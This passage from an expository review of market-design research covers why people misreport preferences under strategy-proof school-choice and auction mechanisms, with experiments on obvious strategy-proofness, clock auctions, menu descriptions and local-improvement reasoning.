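Some people may misreport even though they understand the rule, because they care about more than the school they get. Suppose a student values school A at 10 and school B at 6, and is certain of B if she does not get A. With a 10 per cent chance of A, an honest list is worth 6.4 to her on average, compared with 6 if she leaves A out. But if the disappointment of being rejected by A lowers the value of her outcome by 0.5, the honest list is worth 5.95 on average, and she does better to leave A out. If her chance of A were 50 per cent, she would list it.

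A loss-averse student's list can be her best choice given everything she cares about, yet not show which school she would rather attend. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2021) analyse such preferences in *School Choice and Loss Aversion*. Meisner has also studied people who enjoy getting something they ranked highly. Such a person might rank an unfunded place first because she expects to get it.

A third explanation is that misreporting often does the applicant no harm. If a student has no chance of getting into a school, she can leave it out or rank it anywhere without affecting her own result. This explanation fits the finding by Hassidim and colleagues that applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely as others to make the funding mistake.

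But this explanation does not show why people bother to misreport. Leaving a school out may save effort, but the 73 Israeli lists that ranked the unfunded place above the funded one included both, so they saved no effort that way. Nor could anyone in the parents' experiment, where everyone had to rank every school. The explanation also does not cover costly misreports, and Hassidim and colleagues estimate that a non-negligible number of applicants lost funding through their mistake.

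Several tests could separate these explanations.

| | Favourite school is safe | Small but real chance | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not see the incentives | May misreport | May misreport | May misreport |
| Wants to avoid disappointment | Honest | May misreport | May misreport |
| Misreports only when it is free | Honest | Honest | May misreport |

An experimenter could therefore vary people's chances of admission and tell them exactly what those chances are. To separate misunderstanding from disappointment, she could also make sure participants understand why no false ranking can get them a better school. People who had only misunderstood should then report truthfully, but people who dislike rejection would still have a reason to misreport.

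Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Li in which participants ranked money prizes under serial dictatorship after receiving a strong hint about their place in the order. Nearly 30 per cent of the lists were false, and a hint of a late place made people more likely to misreport. So poor prospects can cause misreporting even if ability plays no part, but this result is compatible with all three explanations.

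The evidence is mixed on whether people with higher ability report more truthfully. Medical students with better academic records were less likely to say they had ranked strategically. But in the parents' experiment, participants who did better on a test of reasoning with patterns were less likely to submit their true ranking. Under DA they still got slightly better schools than others, which suggests that many of their misreports were harmless.

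### When the list is too short

A limit on the length of lists removes the dominant strategy in DA. Suppose a student values schools A, B and C at 10, 9 and 6. She has a 5 per cent chance of getting into A and an independent 10 per cent chance of getting into B, and she is sure of a place at C, but she can list only two schools. Listing A and B is worth less than 1.4 on average, because she will probably end up with nothing. Listing A and C is worth 6.2, and listing B and C is worth 6.3, so she does best to leave out A, her favourite.

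If the number of schools a student can list is limited, and she lists both B and C, she should still put B above C if she prefers it. Deferred acceptance treats her list as if she found every other school unacceptable, and a student with those preferences has no reason to reverse the order. So ranking two listed schools in the wrong order is a mistake with or without a limit, but leaving out a school can be the best response to a limit.

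Whether a rule limits the length of lists matters when comparing studies. A limit cannot explain what the parents or the medical students did, because the parents had to rank every school and the students may list up to 700 programmes. The students pay extra to list more than 20, but they typically list 11. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) gives examples of serial dictatorship with limited lists in Chicago, Singapore, Turkey and Japanese daycare. Applicants there who omit places they have little chance of getting may be responding sensibly to the rule.

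Beuermann and Pariguana (2026), in *Constrained School Choice and the Demand for Effective Schools*, studied what happened when Barbados reduced the number of secondary schools parents could list. Parents there choose schools before they know their child's entrance exam score. After the reform, they became much less likely to list the most selective schools, but assignments changed little. Most parents who left these schools out had judged their child's chances well. Among students who scored high enough for a selective school, fewer than 10 per cent had parents who had not applied to one.

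### Telling students their chances

If people misreport because they misjudge their chances, better information might help. New York City has shown families their lottery numbers since 2022, and in 2024 it began rating each applicant's chance at each high-school programme as high, medium or low.

Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, tested how such information affects students' earlier decision about whether to find out which school they prefer. In their experiment, three students chose between two schools in a random order. School A had one place, worth 30 Australian dollars. School B had room for everyone and was worth either 40 or 10 dollars to each student, with equal probability. Before choosing, a student could pay to learn how much School B was worth to them.

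The value of this information depends on a student's place in the order. The first student can always choose A, so learning that B is worth 40 dollars gains her 10. This happens half the time, so the information is worth 5 dollars to her on average. If she does not buy it, she should take A, since B is worth only 25 dollars on average. The second student then has no choice to make, so the information is worth nothing to him. If the first student does buy it, she leaves A free half the time, which makes the information worth 2.50 dollars to the second student.

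Artemov and Pan divided 180 participants into three groups. Before deciding whether to pay for information, one group knew their exact place in the order, another knew only whether they were last, and the third knew nothing about their place. In theory, telling participants only whether they were last would produce the highest total earnings at the costs tested. Two students who might each be first both have good reason to buy the information, but a student who knows she is second has less.

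Participants did best with full knowledge and worst with none. They found it hard to work out that their own chance of getting A rises when students ahead of them buy information. Among those whose chances depended on others, 40 per cent consistently responded in the right direction with full knowledge, compared with 19 per cent with none. Telling participants their exact chances did not remove all the mistakes. About 17 per cent were willing to pay for information they could not use because they had no chance of getting A.

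Disclosure had no detectable effect on the choice of school itself, which participants got right 93.6 per cent of the time. Artemov and Pan had deliberately made that choice easy by letting students pick in turn instead of submitting lists. Their results therefore support giving families this information before they start looking at schools, but do not show whether it would lead them to submit more truthful rankings.

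In Mexico City, Bobba and Frisancho told students how well they could expect to do in the exam that sets their priority for high school. Students who had underestimated themselves then tended to list more academic schools and became more likely to get into one. Bobba and Frisancho concluded that the students had learned about their academic ability. Hassidim and colleagues find it more plausible that the students had learned about their chances of admission, and that pessimistic students had been leaving out schools they wanted.

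The same information could discourage a student with poor chances from listing a school. If she has no chance, leaving the school out doesn't change her assignment. But if the forecast is wrong, or she reads "low" as "none", she may lose a place she would have won. The wording may matter too. Artemov and Pan cite an experiment by Haeringer and co-authors (2026) in which the way admission chances were presented strongly affected the submitted lists, with effects that varied from person to person.

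### What submitted rankings reveal

Three quarters of parents under DA did not submit their true ranking, but only 13 per cent lost anything by it. Many of the false lists were as good for the parent as the true one, so the low rate of truth-telling does not settle whether the theory failed. Better evidence is that parents were no more honest under DA than under the two rules that sometimes reward lying, and that they misreported in similar ways under all three. They do not seem to have been responding to the difference in incentives, although their misreports hurt them less under DA.

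A parent who ranks a popular school too low loses nothing if her child could not have got in, but she cannot always be sure of that beforehand. Misreports can also affect other people by undoing the stability that deferred acceptance provides when everyone is honest. Under the lists that parents submitted, about 14 per cent of them would have preferred, over their assigned school, one that admitted someone with lower priority.

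Researchers often use submitted rankings to estimate what families want and to predict the effects of new policies. If misreporting is common, they cannot take the rankings at face value, even under a strategy-proof rule. A literal reading of the Israeli rankings would imply that many applicants would rather not receive funding. The errors also would not average out, because weaker applicants make them more often.

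If most misreports are harmless, the assignments may be more reliable evidence of students' preferences than the lists. Suppose schools A, B and C admit students with scores of at least 80, 70 and 60. A student with a score of 75 lists B and C, and gets B. A researcher who trusts her list will conclude that she prefers B to A. One who assumes only that she got the school she likes most among those open to her will conclude that she prefers B to C, but will learn nothing about A. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) reviews this approach, which relies on the assignment being stable, and several others.

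Assuming that reported lists are truthful can reverse a conclusion about policy. When Beuermann and Pariguana took the Barbados lists as true preferences and accounted for the quality of the other pupils, they found no evidence that parents cared how much a school improved its pupils' exam results and later wages. When they assumed only that each child got the school the parents liked most among those that would admit the child, they found that parents valued both. The most effective schools were also the most selective, so parents who left them off their lists because admission seemed out of the question had appeared not to want them.

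The cautious assumption fails whenever a misreport leaves someone with a worse assignment. In the parents' experiment, it would have been wrong for the 14 per cent who preferred to their own school one that had admitted someone with lower priority. If an Israeli applicant lost funding by ranking the unfunded place first, a researcher using the assumption would wrongly infer from the assignment that the applicant preferred to pay.

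## Making the dominant strategy easier to recognise

Two mechanisms can produce the same result when everyone is truthful but differ in how easily people see that truthfulness is best. For example, choosing a bid in a sealed second-price auction amounts to choosing when to drop out of an auction in which the price rises until one bidder is left. Yet Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that bidders overbid in the sealed auction but dropped out of the rising-price auction when the price was close to their values. An organiser may therefore be able to reduce misreporting by choosing a clearer format, without changing who should get what.

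### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li explains the difference with a stricter form of dominance. It compares the truthful strategy with each alternative, starting from the first point where the two call for different actions. The truthful strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome from that point is always at least as good as the alternative's best possible outcome. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every participant has such a strategy.

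In symbols, let u(s, s₋ᵢ) be a participant's utility when she follows strategy s and the others do s₋ᵢ. Ordinary dominance compares s with another strategy s′ while the others do the same thing on both sides. Obvious dominance requires

min u(s, s₋ᵢ) ≥ max u(s′, s₋ᵢ),

where the minimum and the maximum each run over everything the others might do that is consistent with reaching that point.

The table applies this test to a bidder who values an object at 10.

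| Her decision | Truthful choice | Its worst result | Alternative | Its best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rising price is at 7 | Stay until 10 | 0 | Leave now | 0 |
| The rising price reaches 10 | Leave | 0 | Stay | 0 |
| She submits a sealed bid | Bid 10 | 0 | Bid 11 | 10 |

With a rising price, her strategy passes the test at every step. If she stays in at 7 and leaves at 10, she either wins at a profit or gets nothing, whereas if she leaves at 7 she is certain to get nothing. The sealed auction fails the test because a bid of 10 could lose, while a bid of 11 could win the object for free if all the rivals bid 0.

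A bid of 10 would also have won against rivals who bid 0. To see this, the bidder has to go through the possible rival bids one at a time and compare her own two bids in each case, which economists call *contingent reasoning*. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person can recognise as dominant without contingent reasoning. Someone who cannot reason this way knows which outcomes each of her strategies might bring, but not how those outcomes compare when the others' actions are held fixed. She cannot tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, since in both she either wins at a price no higher than her bid or gets nothing. Bidding above one's value can be profitable in a third-price auction, so she cannot be sure that bidding her value is best in either.

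The revelation principle therefore does not extend to obvious dominance, which the rising-price auction has and its direct version, the sealed second-price auction, lacks.

Obvious strategy-proofness also protects against coalitions whose members would all gain by departing from truthful play. The first member to depart would be at a point where some outcome of deviating is better for her than some outcome of truthful play, which the definition rules out. Participants also need less trust in the organiser. Li shows that an organiser can run a rule in an obviously strategy-proof way exactly when it works with separate promises to each participant, who could in principle detect any breach of the promise made to her from what she sees herself.

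### Li's experiment

Li tested the idea with 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions and half played ten rising-price auctions, for prizes worth up to 130 dollars. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant of its auction, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to 3 dollars and pay that amount on top of the second-highest bid. Finally, the groups divided four money prizes by serial dictatorship. In some groups everyone submitted a ranked list, and in others people picked prizes in turn.

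| | Sealed bids or lists | Rising price or picking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship, rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Serial dictatorship, rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The auction rows show the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid truthfully. The winner of a standard auction should have earned about 4 dollars on average, which is less than the average gap in the sealed version. The last two rows show the share of games in which someone's mistake changed the result.

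Prizes in the serial dictatorship were worth at most 1.25 dollars, so participants might not have cared enough to think. Li therefore ran a single round with prizes twelve times as large and 404 new participants. Forty per cent of games with lists still ended in the wrong result, compared with 8 per cent when people picked in turn. Those who submitted a false list lost 2.30 dollars on average.

### What made the rising price easier

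Zhang (2026) observes in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that Li's two auctions differed in more than obviousness. In the rising-price auction, bidders also watched the price climb step by step and saw how many rivals remained. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in a 2022 replication by adding three intermediate formats between Li's two.

| Format | How people bid | What they see before the final results | Obviously strategy-proof |
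|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | One sealed bid | Nothing | No |
| Sealed, then clock | One sealed bid | A price clock that carries out the bids | No |
| Sealed, then clock with exits | One sealed bid | The clock and the number of bidders left | No |
| Live clock | Stay or leave at each price | The clock | Yes |
| Live clock with exits | Stay or leave at each price | The clock and the number of bidders left | Yes |

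On average, bids again differed from bidders' values by much more in the sealed auction than in the live clock auction where bidders could see rivals leave. After the first three rounds, showing a clock to people who had already submitted sealed bids accounted for about half of that difference. Live bidding, the only change that makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, accounted for another 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. Seeing rivals leave during live bidding accounted for the remaining almost 40 per cent, although it should not matter to a bidder who knows her own value.

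The clock mainly prevented people from learning to overbid. Participants in every format bid too little at first. In the plain sealed auction, about 40 per cent of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro, while fewer than 20 per cent did in each of the other formats.

Live bidding did help in the first round, when sealed bids were off by 12 to 15 euros on average and live bids by 6 to 10. Bidders who watched the clock after submitting a sealed bid caught up within a round or two. The early advantage may have come from familiarity, since it did not appear when the groups moved on to Li's unfamiliar variant, but their ten rounds of experience by then could also explain its absence. The experiment leaves open whether obviousness helps people who take part only once, such as parents ranking schools.

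### Letting people see more

Showing bidders who has left a rising-price auction for one object does no harm, because staying until the price reaches one's value remains dominant. In other mechanisms, information about what others have done can destroy the dominant strategy. Suppose Ana values an object at 40 and bids first in a second-price auction, and Ben sees her bid before making his own. Ben might plan, oddly, to bid 0 if she bids 30 and 100 if she bids anything else. Against that plan she should bid 30. Truthful bidding is then only an ex post equilibrium, meaning that it is best for her if Ben also bids truthfully.

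Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, point to several experiments in which people did better under transparent mechanisms than under less transparent ones with a dominant strategy. In one, Kagel and Levin studied a rising-price auction for several identical units. People bid more honestly when they could see rivals reduce their demands, even though honest bidding was then no longer a dominant strategy.

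Nagel and Saitto propose a standard between the two. It requires that each participant have a strategy that would be dominant if the others could not react to what they see, and that any combination of such strategies be an ex post equilibrium. They show that eBay's auction meets this standard. The site reveals the losing bids so far but hides the highest one, and revealing anything more would violate the standard. Ana is safe unless somebody adopts a plan like Ben's, and a bidder has no profit motive to do so. Nagel and Saitto consider this much openness riskier when bidders meet repeatedly and might collude.

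### Where no obvious version exists

Many strategy-proof rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. Li proves that when each participant either gets one unit or does not, essentially the only obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are generalised clock auctions. In these auctions, the organiser offers each person terms that only get worse for her, and she can leave when they do. Online platforms cannot easily use them because, as Nagel and Saitto note, all the bidders have to be present at the same time.

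In serial dictatorship, letting people pick in turn is enough to make the dominant strategy easy to recognise, because each person gets the object they pick. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* (Pycia and Troyan, 2016) proves that when there are no payments and people's preferences can vary widely, serial dictatorship in a random order is the only mechanism that is obviously strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and symmetric between participants.

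No way of running top trading cycles (TTC) makes truth-telling an obviously dominant strategy for three or more people with unrestricted preferences. Li's proof needs only three owners, say Ana, Ben and Cal, who own rooms A, B and C and each prefer both of the other rooms to their own.

1. Under any procedure, somebody must be the first to act on which of the other two rooms they prefer. Say it is Ana, and she prefers B.
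2. If she acts truthfully, Ben may turn out to want C and Cal to want B. They swap, and Ana keeps A, her least favourite.
3. If she pretends to prefer C, Cal may turn out to want A. She and Cal swap, and she gets C.
4. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of telling the truth. The same argument applies if Ben or Cal goes first.

Deferred acceptance (DA) has the same problem. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2015 that, for some school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce DA's assignments. If all schools rank students in the same order, DA gives the same result as serial dictatorship, so students can pick in turn. But DA is usually chosen because schools have different priorities. According to Nagel and Saitto, a stable assignment is compatible with obvious strategy-proofness only in strongly restricted cases.

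### Obvious rules outside auctions

Even where an obvious version exists, it may not improve the result. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had pairs of participants divide 20 units of a good. Each participant had an ideal amount and lost a dollar for every unit above or below it. The *uniform rule* gives both 10 if both want at least 10 or both want at most 10. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets that amount, and the other gets the rest. Ideals of 17 and 5 therefore lead to a division of 15 and 5, and ideals of 3 and 13 lead to 7 and 13.

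In the direct version, both people report their ideal amounts at the same time. In the obviously strategy-proof version, both start with 10 units and say whether they want one more, one less or no change. If one wants more and the other wants less, one unit moves between them, and this repeats until one of them stops. A person who has not reached her ideal amount risks nothing by continuing, because if the other stops, she keeps what she has.

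The direct version led to the uniform rule's result about half the time, and the obvious version did no better. Individual decisions matched the dominant strategy more often in the obvious version than in any other, but participants had to make several decisions. With ideals of 17 and 5, each person has to choose correctly six times. Someone who gets each choice right 95 per cent of the time would get all six right only 74 per cent of the time. If either person stops too early, the result is fixed for both.

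The direct version also allowed some harmless misreports. If the other person honestly reports 5, the person who wants 17 gets 15 by reporting any number from 15 to 20. Participants knew each other's ideals, and many seem to have guessed correctly what the other would report. This makes the experiment a hard test for obviousness, which is meant to spare people such guesses. The comparison is also weaker because Brown and colleagues ran the obvious version in 2021 and the others in 2017.

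The most successful version kept the direct rule and showed both people their tentative reports and the resulting division until time ran out. As in the auctions, feedback helped a great deal even though it did not make truthful reporting obviously dominant.

*Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, August 2026) reports an experiment that is more favourable to obviousness. It studied groups of five people who each own one object, such as a work shift. The objects lie in order along a line, and preferences are single-peaked. Like top trading cycles, the *Crawler*, a rule devised by Sophie Bade, reallocates the objects efficiently, and it has an obviously strategy-proof version. Each person first chooses to stay put or to move left or right. If she moves, she advances one object at a time, when the holder of the next one agrees to trade, and at each step she only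 has to decide whether to stop or continue.

Chernulich and colleagues compared static and gradual versions of both rules. They chose 20 combinations of preferences and initial objects for which all four versions give the same result if everyone is honest, so any difference in welfare had to come from behaviour.

| | Submit a full ranking | Decide step by step |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | Strategy-proof | Not obviously strategy-proof, no better than the static version |
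| Crawler | Strategy-proof | Obviously strategy-proof, the most efficient of the four |

Chernulich and colleagues attribute the gradual Crawler's advantage to its simple choice between stopping and continuing. The rule alone does not explain the advantage, because the gradual Crawler beat the static Crawler. Moving in steps does not explain it either, because it did not help TTC. The gradual Crawler and gradual TTC both showed people when somebody else had received the object they had chosen, so that kind of feedback cannot explain the difference between the two versions.

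Participants in the gradual Crawler made a truthful first choice more often than those in any other version, but they were not the most likely to be truthful throughout. The rationing experiment showed a similar difference between single decisions and complete plans. In the Crawler, however, the improvement came in the early decisions that mattered most for welfare.

### Explaining the menu

An organiser who cannot change the procedure may still be able to explain it better. Most explanations of DA describe how applications and rejections work, leaving participants to work out for themselves that honesty is best. Gonczarowski and colleagues proposed explaining menus instead. The other participants' reports determine which items are on a participant's menu, and she receives the one she ranks highest.

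Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) gave participants different explanations of deferred acceptance, tested how well they understood the procedure and its strategy-proofness, and had them submit rankings for real money.

An interactive display helped many participants learn to calculate DA's results correctly, but this did not mean that they understood why a false ranking could not help them. Similarly, most parents in the previous section's experiment passed a quiz on the procedure and then submitted a false ranking. A menu description was significantly better than the other descriptions at teaching people why a false ranking could not help them.

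On average, the descriptions had only small effects on behaviour. But people whose understanding of strategy-proofness was above a certain level ranked truthfully at very high rates. A description that improves someone's understanding from poor to moderate may therefore not change what she does. The experiment varied the descriptions, not understanding itself, so those who scored well may have ranked truthfully more often partly because they were more attentive or able.

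Other tests of menu descriptions have had mixed results. *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* reports that a similar description of TTC increased truthful reporting, with a larger effect among participants who were good with numbers. Zhang reports that a menu description did not change truthful bidding in a sealed second-price auction.

A student who reads a menu description without the mechanics must also take it on trust that her own list cannot change her menu. The organisers of the American medical match once wrongly believed their rule was strategy-proof, and they could have made the same claim. A description that shows how the others' reports produce her menu would let her check, but it would be longer.

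### Comparing neighbouring strategies

Zhang's October 2026 paper offers another account of how people recognise a dominant strategy. Li's account compares the worst result of one strategy with the best result of another, so people do not need to match up cases. Zhang's account still compares strategies case by case, but only those that are nearly the same, so few cases remain.

Suppose the bidder with a value of 10 is in a sealed second-price auction with whole-dollar bids and no sale if the highest bids tie. To compare bids of 10 and 14 directly, she has to consider highest rival bids of 10, 11, 12 and 13. But bids of 13 and 14 differ only if the highest rival bid is 13, when a bid of 14 wins at a loss of 3. So 13 is better than 14, and by the same reasoning 12 is better than 13. Below her value, 9 is better than 8 because the two differ only if the highest rival bid is 8, when a bid of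 9 wins at a gain of 2. Wherever she starts, one-dollar improvements lead her to 10 or 11, which are equally good under this tie rule.

Zhang calls a mechanism *local improvement solvable* if, from any starting strategy, a person who keeps moving to a neighbouring strategy that is never worse and sometimes better must end at a dominant one. Which strategies are neighbours depends on how the organiser presents the choice. A bid's neighbours are the next amounts up and down, and a ranking's neighbours are the lists made by swapping two adjacent entries.

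Swaps work well for rankings because, if all rankings are possible and a strategy-proof rule uses no lotteries, swapping two adjacent schools can change a student's own result only from one of those schools to the other. Suppose her first list gets her school x and the swapped list gets her a different school y. If the first list is her true ranking, she must not gain by sending the second, so the first list ranks x above y. By the same argument, the second list ranks y above x. The lists disagree about only one pair, so x and y must be the two schools she swapped. She therefore needs to ask only which of the two she prefers.

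The method can stall if she knows that some swap makes no difference. Suppose she is second in a serial dictatorship, her true order is K, L, M, N, and she has listed K, M, N, L. She will always get K or M, so swapping N and L changes nothing, while swapping K and M or M and N can only make her worse off. No single swap improves the list, even though it gives her M instead of L whenever the first person takes K.

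Two games show how far this account departs from Li's. In the first, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10 and receive that number plus 20 times the other player's. Raising one's number by 1 always earns 1 more, so 10 is plainly best. But it is not obviously dominant, because picking 10 might earn only 10, while picking 9 might earn 209. The second game is Sudoku with a prize for the correct solution. With no other players, the correct solution is obviously dominant, since it wins for certain and everything else loses. But correcting one of two mistakes still wins nothing, so a player cannot reach the solution through small changes that each earn more. Li acknowledges this gap in his definition, noting that every multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy.

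Zhang's account predicts that people will do better when the organiser draws their attention to neighbouring strategies. A rising price does this, because leaving now or staying for one more step is a choice between two adjacent bids. A clock that carries out a sealed bid also does this. That could explain why it closed about half of the gap between the sealed auction and the live clock with exits, even though it does not make truthful bidding obviously dominant. But people who watched the clock may instead have learned from seeing the results of their bids, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

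Zhang also draws on an experiment by Bó and Hakimov (2024), in which participants picked one object at a time from a menu and picked again if they lost it. Because a pick can fail, this format is not obviously strategy-proof. Replacing submitted lists with menus raised truthful play under TTC from 35 to 55 per cent for one kind of priorities and from 56 to 67 per cent for another. Under serial dictatorship, the rate rose only from 72 to 75 per cent, which could be due to chance, while an obviously strategy-proof version reached 98 per cent. Obvious strategy-proofness therefore seems to increase truthful play beyond what menus achieve, although participants in that version did not receive better objects than those who picked from menus.

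The account does not explain why people bid too high more often than too low in sealed auctions, or why seeing rivals leave helps. Zhang has not run an experiment but proposes one that would hold obviousness fixed by comparing two rising-price auctions for several identical units, neither of them obviously strategy-proof. In one, bidders would say at each price how many units they still want, and in the other they would decide about one unit at a time. If people bid more truthfully in the second, obvious strategy-proofness could not be the reason.
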